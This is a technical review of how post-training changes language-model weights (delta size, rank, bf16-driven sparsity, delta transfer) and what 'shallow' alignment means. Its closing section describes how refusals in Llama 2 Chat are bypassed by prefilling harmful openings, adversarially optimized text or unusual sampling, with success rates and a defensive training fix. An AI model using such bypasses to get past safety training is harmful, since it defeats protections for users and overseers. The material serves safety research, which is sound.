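*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* measured how much the weights changed in eight pairs of base and instruct models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. Almost every array of weights changed (all but two of 339 in Qwen2.5 7B), but the base and instruct weights in each transformer block had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The average relative distance, which is the length of the delta divided by the length of the base weights, ranged from 0.006 for Mistral 7B to 0.156 for Llama 3.2 1B, above the upper limit of 0.13 given in the abstract.

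For two sets of weights with equal norm, the relative distance is √(2(1 − cosine)), so a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14. Four Qwen2.5 models with extensive further pretraining on code or mathematics had cosines of 0.53 to 0.75 with their base models, so ordinary post-training changes the weights little by comparison.

A small change to the weights can still have a large effect. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, added random numbers to the weights of the Qwen3 0.6B base model, scaled so that each matrix changed as much as it did in post-training. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. The real delta produces an instruct model that scores 64.5%.

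A large weight change can also leave behavior unchanged, because reordering a network's units doesn't affect its function. When *Block-Level* reordered the units of one feed-forward block in Qwen2.5 1.5B, the block's cosine similarity with the instruct model's block dropped from 1.000 to 0.002. The size of a delta is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's behavior has changed.

### A few strong directions and a long tail

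Whether post-training deltas have low rank depends on the measure, and Altaf shows how much. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B separately on 10,000 instruction examples and on the same number of tokens of Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. The table gives three measures as a share of the maximum rank, averaged over the model's attention and feed-forward matrices. The first counts the directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest, and the second counts those needed to reach 90% of the delta's squared length.

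| Matrix | Directions above 1% | Directions for 90% | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta from instruction examples | 0.973 | 0.541 | 0.097 |
| Delta from Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.531 | 0.093 |
| Delta from Python code | 0.975 | 0.543 | 0.094 |
| Delta from scrambled Wikipedia | 0.941 | 0.440 | 0.042 |
| Pretrained weights themselves | 0.976 | 0.590 | 0.178 |
| Random noise | 0.996 | 0.716 | 0.436 |

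The instruction delta is almost indistinguishable from noise by the first measure, but 4.5 times more concentrated than noise by stable rank. The measures differ because the delta has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the delta's squared length, against 0.6% for noise, so the delta is clearly concentrated but far from a rank-one change. Reaching 90% of the squared length takes more than half of all directions.

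The same pattern appeared in thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion weights. Their deltas used 91 to 99 percent of the available directions by the first measure, but their stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. Earlier work that also counted directions had reported that updates from reinforcement learning and preference optimization are nearly full rank.

The concentration isn't specific to alignment either. In Qwen, the deltas from instructions, Wikipedia and code had nearly the same stable rank, and in SmolLM2 360M, the instruction delta's stable rank fell between those of the other two. In both models, the most concentrated delta came from scrambled text, from which a model can learn little beyond word frequencies, and Altaf doesn't know why.

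He also ran preference optimization on 10,000 pairs of answers, and again after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. On new pairs, the model trained on the original data favored the preferred answer 65% of the time, and the model trained on the half-swapped data did so 51% of the time, which is chance. Yet the two deltas had almost the same stable rank (0.053 and 0.055), and their main directions overlapped about as much as those of two runs with real preferences. The shape of a delta therefore can't show that a model has learned preferences, though this was one small model with fairly weak preference learning, and stronger training might produce a more distinctive delta.

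Some researchers have looked at the rank of the whole weight matrix instead of the delta. *GRRR (2026)* finds that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave the singular values of the weights almost unchanged, even when the resulting models behave differently. The 2025 paper on Timber, a method for editing post-trained models, treats a similar result as evidence that post-training is superficial.

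Altaf's random change undermines that inference. It altered the effective rank of Qwen3 0.6B's weights by only 0.5% but destroyed the model's arithmetic. A second change, with the same singular values as the real delta but random directions, did the same damage. The effect depends on which directions change. Singular values don't record this, so no measure based on them alone can distinguish the second change from the real delta.

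### Storing a delta coarsely

A delta can have many dimensions and still need little storage. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025), in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, kept only the sign of each weight's change, with one learned scale for each row or column of a matrix. If a row has its own scale, every weight in it moves up or down by the same amount. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this took 2.98 gigabytes, about a fifth of a full checkpoint.

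The compressed model averaged 70.2% on five multiple-choice tests, against 69.3% for the original. The differences for Qwen3 14B and Phi-4-reasoning were also below one point. But the tests cover mostly common sense and simple science, and the comparison leaves out the base model, which might have scored about as well. The results therefore don't show how much of post-training's effect survived compression.

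In *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct lost some performance on GSM8K, a harder test, when they either stored one bit per entry of the delta or kept only its strongest directions. When they sorted the entries into 16 groups by size and replaced each entry's size with its group's average, the model did at least as well as the original.

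They also tested whether an entry's size or its sign matters more. Keeping the signs but replacing the individual sizes with random ones that had the same average worked about as well as giving every entry the average size. Changing the average did more harm. The signs therefore seem to matter more than the individual sizes, but the model still performed well after the researchers flipped the signs of a small random share of entries and enlarged the rest to compensate.

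Deleting each entry of the delta with probability ½ and doubling the entries that remain leaves each entry's expected value unchanged. To first order, the loss changes by the sum, over all entries, of the change in the entry times its gradient. Over billions of entries, the random positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so the loss changes little. When Tang, Yu and colleagues instead used the sign of that product to choose which entries to shrink, the errors no longer canceled, and accuracy fell from about 76% to between 0% and 27%.

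This tolerance is hard to reconcile with Altaf's results with random changes. Deleting half the entries and doubling the others moves the weights a distance equal to the delta's length, and a random change of that length cut the accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B's instruct model from 64.5% to 11.9%. Yet researchers have deleted 90% of the entries of larger models' deltas in this way with little loss. Larger models may tolerate random changes better, or their deltas may be smaller relative to their weights.

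Coarse storage reduces a delta's precision, not its number of dimensions. Storing only a sign for each of seven billion weights still records seven billion separate values, and the resulting matrices generally have high rank.

### Training inside a small subspace

A different question is how many quantities training needs to adjust, whatever the delta of ordinary training looks like. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, answered it for small classification tasks. They wrote the model's weights as

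θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where θ₀ is the pretrained model, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random map that spreads those numbers over all the weights. Training adjusts only z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, it was 207 for judging whether two sentences paraphrase each other and 774 for a similar task with pairs of questions.

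These numbers are very low. They fell further as pretraining went on and were higher for harder tasks. But reaching 90% of full fine-tuning's accuracy is easier than recovering 90% of its accuracy gain. If full fine-tuning gets 85% right on a yes-or-no task, the threshold is 76.5%, and a model that starts at 50% by guessing needs only about three quarters of the gain to reach it. The result also comes from fine-tuning on one classification task at a time, not from training an assistant.

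An update confined to a small subspace can still have high rank, because each number in z scales a random pattern that covers all the weights, and such a pattern usually has full rank in every matrix. Conversely, a rank-one adapter for every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about three million trainable weights, because each matrix needs its own pair of vectors.

Low-rank (LoRA) adapters, which restrict the delta to a product of two thin matrices, provide the evidence closest to real post-training. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Its supervised training used the Tülu 3 instruction data and a set of worked reasoning examples.

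High-rank adapters reduced the loss as fast as full fine-tuning did. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first, then slowed at a point that depended on their rank, apparently because they ran out of capacity. A high-rank adapter can still be large. One of rank 256 on all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 700 million weights, nearly a tenth as many as the model.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank-one adapters matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the rewards provide. Every token of a supervised example can provide information, but the reward for a whole answer provides at most about one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore provides at most about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the rank-one adapter's three million weights. The estimate applies to reinforcement learning that updates the model from a single score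 at the end of each answer.

Adapters fell short in three situations:

- **Too much data.** When a dataset held more information than the adapter could store, training became less efficient. Pretraining-sized datasets are the extreme case.
- **Large batches.** The loss suffered more than in full fine-tuning as the batch grew, and a higher rank didn't help.
- **Attention layers only.** An adapter of rank 256 on the attention layers did worse than one of rank 128 on the feed-forward layers, although both had about 250 million weights.

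These results show that a low-rank solution often exists, but they don't show that full fine-tuning finds it. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different singular-value structures. Thinking Machines compared losses and rewards, so its experiments don't establish that the two methods have the same side effects, for example on refusals. It also didn't run a complete recipe of supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning through one low-rank adapter.

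### Directions that control a trait

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A direction in activation space is a fixed list of the same length. Adding it to the activations can strengthen a behavior, and subtracting it can weaken that behavior. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described such directions for character traits, such as sycophancy, and called them persona vectors. They compute each one by averaging the activations over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average over answers that don't. Other researchers have linked refusal to a single direction.

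The same idea works in the weights. One fine-tunes a model on a small set of answers that show a trait, and fine-tunes another copy on answers that show the opposite. If the resulting weights are θ₊ and θ₋, the direction for the trait is

w = θ₊ − θ₋

Whatever both copies learned, such as the topics of the questions or the style of the answers, largely cancels out. In experiments with sycophancy, adding or subtracting w changed the substance of a model's answers as well as their tone, and it often generalized further beyond the narrow training examples than adding a direction to the activations did. The cosine similarity between a weight direction like w and a later change in the weights also helped detect training that makes a model broadly misaligned. The tasks were simple, though, and the tests of side effects were limited.

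These directions are low-dimensional mostly because of how the researchers made them. They fine-tuned the copies with low-rank adapters, so w has at most twice the rank of one adapter. Any delta, even the one that turns a base model into a full assistant, is a single direction in weight space, so being able to scale it with a single factor doesn't show that it contains only one change.

A trait direction also captures only one behavior. A whole post-training run teaches a model to answer questions, follow formats, refuse some requests and solve problems, and each of these could have its own direction. So although individual traits have simple controls, a few directions may not account for all of these behaviors together.

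### Why transfer doesn't settle the number of dimensions

The deltas from whole post-training runs are small relative to the weights in the models studied, and low-rank adapters with enough capacity can match individual stages of training. But the deltas of ordinary training don't have low rank, and the evidence that a few directions control behavior comes from single traits rather than whole runs.

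Successful transfer does not support any of the four claims. Adding a delta back to its own base reproduces the post-trained model exactly, whatever the delta's size or rank, so adding it to a model that differs only slightly from that base will work nearly as well. Transfer between Llama 3.0 and 3.1 may be due more to the similarity of the two base models than to any simplicity in the delta.

For more distant targets, success depends on the interaction term δᵀHτ. A small delta tends to make this term smaller, but the delta's rank does not determine the term, which can be zero even when the delta has full rank.

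Low dimension does not guarantee transfer either. In the example of two-unit networks with their units in different orders, the delta from one network changed a single weight, but adding it to the other strengthened the response to the wrong input.

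## Why reinforcement learning appears to change few parameters

Supervised fine-tuning changes nearly every stored weight, but the preference-optimization and reinforcement-learning stages that follow it seem to leave most weights exactly as they were, so most entries in their deltas are zero. Much of this effect comes from the 16-bit format in which developers store weights. It is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that these stages work on a small part of the network, which might be easy to move to another model.

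### Five to thirty percent of the weights

Update sparsity is the share of stored weights that have the same value before and after training. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured it on released checkpoints covering ten models and seven algorithms. They counted four preference-optimization methods as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, which they summarize as 5 to 30 percent changing.

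| Model | Last training stage | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Reinforcement learning | 68.5% |
| Eurus 2 7B | Reinforcement learning | 77.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Preference optimization | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning, straight from the base model | 86.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Preference optimization | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | Preference optimization | 96.0% |

In the models compared, supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged. R1-Zero had no supervised stage and went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so short training runs can't fully explain why reinforcement learning appears to change fewer weights.

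The changed weights were spread about evenly across the layers and nearly all the weight matrices, except for the normalization layers, which rescale activations and hardly changed. The updates also had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank. A sparse matrix can still have full rank, since a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs only the 4,096 entries on its diagonal to be nonzero, or 0.024% of the total.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough to match full training. They trained all of a model's weights, marked the ones that changed, then returned to the starting model and trained it again on the same data with the other weights frozen. With preference optimization, the restricted model averaged 41.9% on five tests, against 40.3% for the fully trained one. With PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method, it scored 72.2% against 69.8% on 500 competition problems.

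The two versions also ended up with similar weights, matching at 94.0% of positions for preference optimization and 90.5% for PRIME. The frozen weights match automatically, which inflates these figures. In the PRIME run analyzed in detail, about 80% of the weights lay outside the changed set. If the same share was frozen in this test, only about half of the weights that were free to move ended at the same value. With a looser tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched.

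The changed weights also overlapped between runs. Two preference-optimization runs that differed only in random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, against 37% expected by chance. The overlap stayed above chance when the data differed, and even when the seed, data and algorithm all differed. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork, which reinforcement learning finds and adjusts.

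### The tolerance

The researchers counted two stored values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A fixed tolerance suits bf16, the models' 16-bit format, poorly because the spacing between neighboring bf16 values depends on their size. Near 0.001, neighboring values are about 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged.

In the appendix, lowering the tolerance from 0.00001 to 0.00000001 reduces the share of unchanged weights from 96.0% to 71.8% for Eurus 7B and from 80.8% to 52.5% for a Mistral model trained on mathematics, but only from 81.4% to 76.0% for Tülu 3 8B. Across the twelve checkpoints compared, between 12% and 50% of weights count as changed under the stricter tolerance. One of them, a Mistral model trained with preference optimization, had 47% of its weights changed even under the original tolerance.

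*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one of 0.1%. Neighboring bf16 values always differ by more than that, so a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored bits are identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. The contrast between the two kinds of training therefore remains, though at a lower level than the first paper reported.

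### How a training step rounds away

Seven bits store a weight's finer digits, which gives 128 values between one power of two and the next. Neighboring values between 0.0625 and 0.125 are therefore about 0.0005 apart (0.0625/128).

A training step is usually far smaller. Most developers use the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. A typical step is then about as large as the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 in their own runs. One such step on a weight near 0.1 goes as follows:

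1. The stored value closest to 0.1 is 0.100098, and the next one up is 0.100586.
2. The optimizer adds 0.000001, giving 0.100099.
3. The nearest bf16 value is still 0.100098, so the stored weight doesn't change.

If the trainer stores only the bf16 values, the second step starts again from 0.100098 and is also lost to rounding. The weight will never move, even if every step pushes it in the same direction. Most trainers instead keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, which is precise enough to record the tiny step, and round it to bf16 whenever the model processes text. The small steps add up in the master copy, and after about 245 steps in the same direction, the weight's value there passes the midpoint between the two bf16 values. The rounded weight then jumps to 0.100586.

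The table shows how many steps of 0.000001, all in the same direction, it takes to change the bf16 value of weights of different sizes.

| Size of the weight | Gap between neighboring bf16 values | Steps before the bf16 value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0039 | 1,954 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 245 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000048 | 1 |

Small weights thus change almost immediately, while large ones need hundreds or thousands of steps in the same direction. They need many more if the direction varies. If each step were equally likely to go up or down, a weight near 0.1 would typically need about 60,000 steps (245 squared) to move as far as 245 steps in one direction would take it.

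Rounding also affects the finished model, because saving it in bf16 discards any weight change in the master copy that was too small to reach the next bf16 value.

### Four tests of the rounding explanation

If rounding hides most of the changes, larger steps should reveal them. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate and found that the sparsity largely disappeared, though they report this without figures.

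Storing the weights more precisely should have the same effect. According to Zhu and colleagues, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the sparsity mostly disappeared with 32-bit storage, although the model didn't become better at its task.

The third test measures changes over single training steps. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on mathematics. Across 400 steps, an average of about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change from one step to the next. Yet about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, so the optimizer was updating nearly every weight, but most updates were too small to change the rounded value. In a model with a 32-bit master copy, more than 99.4% of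 the weights were also unchanged per step, so a master copy doesn't remove the effect over a single step.

Miahi and Belilovsky also calculated what share of weights rounding should leave unchanged. A step has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its bf16 value. At their learning rate of 0.000003, most steps can do this only for weights smaller than about 0.0008, and typical weights in language models lie between 0.01 and 1. Even assuming the largest steps that Adam could take, they predicted that 95 to 98 percent of weights would stay the same in one step. They couldn't raise the learning rate much, because training became unstable above about 0.000005. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses higher learning rates, which helps explain why it changes so many more weights.

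The share of weights that change also depends on the optimizer. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares Adam with plain gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by the learning rate without rescaling it. On four combinations of model and task, plain gradient descent left 99.84% to 99.99% of the weights unchanged, against 87% to 92% with Adam. Performance was about the same. Qwen3 8B averaged 55.8% on six math and science tests with plain gradient descent and 55.6% with Adam.

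Plain gradient descent barely moves a weight with a small gradient, while Adam rescales that step to about the usual size. Adding momentum, a running average of past gradients, to plain gradient descent didn't make the updates denser, meaning that they didn't change more weights. Removing momentum from Adam but keeping the rescaling made the updates somewhat denser. Adam's updates are therefore probably denser than those of plain gradient descent because of the rescaling.

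The rank of the update also fell, from about 88% of the maximum with Adam to about 25% with plain gradient descent. Such extreme sparsity limits rank by itself. If only 0.01% of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix change, the update has about 1,700 nonzero entries, so its rank can't exceed 41% of the maximum. Adam changed 8% to 13% of the weights, which is too many for sparsity to usefully limit the rank.

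### Small subnetwork or hidden dense update

Both sides agree that few stored weights change and that separate runs tend to change the same ones. One view is that training acts mainly through a small subnetwork of the pretrained model. The other, which Zhu and colleagues defend, is that training acts on nearly all the weights but favors certain regions, and rounding makes this bias look like sparsity.

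| Question | Small subnetwork | Bias made visible by rounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the unchanged weights receive gradients? | Mostly not | Yes | About 99% of all weights do at each step |
| Does the sparsity survive higher learning rates or 32-bit storage? | Yes | No | It mostly disappears |
| Do separate runs change the same positions? | Yes | Yes | More often than chance |
| Can training succeed with the unchanged weights frozen? | Yes | Yes, if the hidden changes matter little | Yes, in the two cases tested |

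The answers to the first two questions both support the rounding explanation. The original evidence that weights were untouched came from comparing stored checkpoints, which can't distinguish a weight that received no update from one whose updates were too small in total to change its stored bf16 value.

Part of the subnetwork view still holds. People normally run the model with its bf16 weights, where the weights that look unchanged really are unchanged, so the changed ones must account for the whole improvement. With plain gradient descent, changing fewer than 0.2% of the weights was enough. But more than one set of changes can be enough, since the two runs with different seeds shared only about 60% of their changed weights.

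Miahi and Belilovsky also found signs that the hidden changes contribute to learning. In one experiment, four trainers worked in parallel and exchanged only the changes large enough to alter a bf16 value. Each trainer kept the smaller changes in a 32-bit buffer until they added up to a change large enough to exchange. These runs sometimes improved more slowly at first, which the researchers attribute to the changes still in the buffers. By the end they matched runs in which the trainers exchanged everything.

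### Where the changes land

The repeated changes to the same weights still need an explanation. In the PRIME run, about 7% of the weights changed between one saved checkpoint and the next. If those 7% had been chosen at random each time, fewer than a quarter of the weights would have kept their original values over the 21 checkpoints. Nearly 80% did, so later changes often affected the same weights or reversed earlier changes.

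Zhu and colleagues give a three-part explanation for why reinforcement learning appears to change few parameters. First, the model trains on text it has written itself, so each step changes its outputs only a little. The structure of the pretrained weights then steers these small steps away from the directions that matter most to the model's existing abilities. Finally, rounding hides the smallest changes. To support this explanation, they compared five models that other developers had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model with different data and algorithms. In a typical layer, 55 to 60 percent of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance.

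They also tested whether the pattern depends on the pretrained weights. They rotated the weights within attention heads in two layers of Qwen3 4B and also reordered the heads in one of those layers, neither of which changes what the model computes. In the altered layers, the overlap between the positions that changed in this run and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while it stayed high in the other layers.

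This shows that the pattern depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights. It doesn't show that the gradients cause the pattern, since rotation also changes which individual weights are small. Rounding alone would make small weights change first in every run, so the pattern would move when the small weights did. The same problem affects their finding that reinforcement learning tends to change small weights and avoid the "principal" ones, which are largest in a low-rank approximation of the matrix.

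An experiment with low-rank adapters gives better evidence for steering. Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary adapters with PiSSA, a variant that starts from the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. PiSSA gave no clear gain in reinforcement learning, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier. Adapters store their changes in separate matrices, so the rounding of large pretrained weights is a less likely cause. But PiSSA also starts with larger adapter weights, so the same learning rate may affect the model differently.

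Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler explanation, that updates are sparse when a model trains on text it would be likely to write itself. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while preference optimization without earlier supervised training on similar data left only about 7% unchanged. Reinforcement learning itself therefore does not cause the sparsity. However, these comparisons include public checkpoints, whose learning rates and training lengths probably differed too.

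Their 2026 paper suggests how the kind of text could matter. The researchers measured how well each new gradient agreed with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. When successive gradients agree, small steps add up until they cross the rounding boundary and change the stored weight, whereas steps from unrelated gradients largely cancel and leave it unchanged. The researchers made this measurement to show that momentum is of little use in reinforcement learning, but it would also explain much of the difference in sparsity.

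### What sparsity means for transfer

A sparse delta still needs shared lineage to transfer, because each nonzero entry refers to a position in the source model. Rotating an attention head, as Zhu and colleagues did, spreads a single changed entry across a whole row of the head, which may be 128 entries wide. The rotated delta has exactly the same effect on the rotated model, but it is no longer sparse. Sparsity therefore depends partly on the coordinates used to represent the weights.

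Sparse changes are not modular either. They are spread across almost every matrix in every layer, and whether a weight changes is strongly related to its size. A separable module would need a function of its own, and these measurements don't show that the changed weights have one. The interaction term δᵀHτ doesn't have to be small when most entries of τ are zero, because the remaining entries can be for the very weights whose effect further pretraining has altered.

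Rounding can also damage a delta in transfer. Suppose reinforcement learning raised a weight of 0.12 by one bf16 step, 0.000488, and further pretraining had moved the same weight in the target to 0.13. Above 0.125, neighboring bf16 values are 0.000977 apart, so the change is half a gap, and rounding either removes it or doubles it. Keeping the sum in 32 bits avoids this. The problem affects only weights that have crossed a power of two, which should be a small share when the two base models are close.

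In most released assistants, the full post-training delta includes the supervised stage, so it isn't sparse. Sparsity therefore doesn't explain the successful transfers between Llama 3.0 and 3.1.

### Do reinforcement-learning deltas transfer better?

The cleanest comparison would transfer the changes from supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning separately. Lin and colleagues come close with Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, because they transfer a delta for each stage. But they measure every delta from the pretrained base, so the later deltas include the changes from earlier stages. Subtracting the previous stage's score from each stage's score gives the gain that stage added, as the table shows for GSM8K.

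| Stage | Tülu 3, on its own base (Llama 3.1) | Tülu 3, on Llama 3.0 | OLMo 2, on its own base | OLMo 2, on the checkpoint 7,000 steps into stage 2 | OLMo 2, on the checkpoint at the end of stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +19.6 | +16.2 | +4.5 | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Preference optimization | +7.9 | +9.3 | +10.8 | +8.8 | +8.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | +3.8 | +4.0 | +2.8 | +2.9 | −0.2 |

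On Llama 3.0, the two later stages kept their full effect, while supervised fine-tuning lost about a sixth of its gain, as expected if sparse changes transferred more easily. The OLMo results show the opposite pattern. Supervised fine-tuning helped the earlier checkpoints more than the base model it was trained from, preference optimization lost about a fifth of its gain, and reinforcement learning had no effect on the more distant checkpoint.

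The gains from reinforcement learning are also too small for a firm comparison. On MATH, Tülu 3's reinforcement-learning stage raised the score by 1.0 point on its own base and lowered it by 0.5 on Llama 3.0. OLMo 2's lowered the score by 1.6 points even on its own base. Lin and colleagues also tried Tülu 3.1, whose last stage uses the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. On GSM8K, Tülu 3.1 scored 89.9 and Llama 3.0 with its delta scored 85.8, a gap of 4.1 points, compared with 2.8 for Tülu 3.

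The Tülu 3 preference-optimization stage left about 80% of the weights unchanged, and its effect transferred to Llama 3.0 without loss. However, most of the effect of the dense supervised stage also transferred. A stronger test would isolate the reinforcement-learning change by subtracting the preference-optimized checkpoint from the final one, then add that difference to a target that has had its own supervised fine-tuning. It would also need a reinforcement-learning stage with larger gains than Tülu 3's, and a supervised delta of the same length for comparison.

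## What "shallow" alignment means, and the evidence for each meaning

When researchers call alignment shallow, they usually mean something about the model's behavior or inner workings. They use the word for four claims, which need different tests. We can learn little about how deeply a weight change affects a model from the change's size, rank and sparsity.

| Claim about post-training | How to test it |
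|---|---|
| It mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer | Compare the base and post-trained models' predictions at each position |
| A small amount of added information can replace it | Give the base model a prompt or a few training examples and score it |
| Further training easily undoes it | Continue training the assistant and measure what it loses |
| It leaves pretrained knowledge and mechanisms in place | Compare the two models' activations, and test what the base model knew |

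Many of these researchers use "alignment" for all post-training, including training that has nothing to do with safety.

### Changes in the first few tokens

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how often a base model and its aligned version would choose different tokens. The aligned model answered 1,000 requests, always picking its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

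Tokens outside the top three were about as rare in two other pairs of models. Most were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", or parts of a refusal, such as "cannot". Words that conveyed facts were usually the base model's first choice too. The two models' predictions grew more alike as an answer went on.

These figures are in line with the 4 to 13 percent of changed tokens that *Logit Grafting* found. But the base model is always given an answer that the aligned model has begun, and without that beginning it might have replied with another question. The experiment therefore shows only that a base model can continue an assistant's answer, which is easier than writing one from the start.

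Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found the same pattern in refusals and argued that it makes models unsafe. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer with tokens h₁, h₂ and so on. The probability that the model gives this answer is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.6 and, once it has started, finishes it with probability 0.9, so it gives the full answer with probability 0.54. Training that only lowers the first probability to 0.001 reduces the total to 0.0009, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But it will still finish 90% of harmful answers when the opening is supplied for it.

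Several results suggest that real models come close to this. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers written by another model, its predictions differed from the base model's mainly at the first few tokens. It gave no harmful answers when it wrote its own opening, but it gave them 42.1% of the time when it had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when it had to continue from the first 40.

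Conversely, the Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already taught it that help rarely follows such an opening.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example refusals put them at the start, since nobody naturally refuses halfway through giving harmful help. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself writes, so once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could correct.

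As a remedy, they trained the chat model on examples that would not arise naturally. They took 256 harmful requests with harmful answers, cut off each answer at a random point within the first 100 tokens, and trained the model to refuse from there. In half the cases, they trained it to refuse from the start, as usual. They also trained it to reproduce its original answers to harmless requests. The table gives the share of harmful answers before and after this training.

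| Test | Llama 2 7B Chat | After the added training |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing from 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Continuing from 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Requests with text optimized to defeat refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for choosing tokens at random | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement was smallest against optimized text, which suggests that there are other ways around a refusal besides a harmful opening.

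Later work has extended the change further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 unsafe answers. Summed over the answer, suppression was about three times as strong as with standard preference optimization. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression over three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with staged training, so the standard method also had some effect beyond the opening. But the test answers resembled the training data, and suppression may be weaker on other kinds of harmful text.

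*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that a model can detect harm late in an answer even if its output doesn't reflect this. The researchers took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it in the middle of an answer, and read the model's activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers got longer, while those at the last ordinary word gave a much weaker signal. Alignment may therefore be shallower in the tokens a model writes than in what it computes.

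### A prompt or a short program in place of post-training

The idea that post-training adds little comes from *LIMA* (2023), which fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on just 1,000 examples. The resulting model did better in comparisons than Alpaca 65B, which had trained on 52 times as much data, and its answers were at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time. It answered safely on 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but on only six of the ten with malicious intent.

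The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with users.

*The Unlocking Spell* went further and left the weights unchanged. Its method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens in front of every request, consisting of a general instruction and three carefully written example answers. One of the examples responds to a morally sensitive question. GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, and ChatGPT graded the safety of the answers to 200 harmful ones. The table gives the average of the six scores, on a scale of one to five, and the gap recovered, which is calculated from those averages.

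| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Official post-trained model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 91% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 | 105% |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 | not available |

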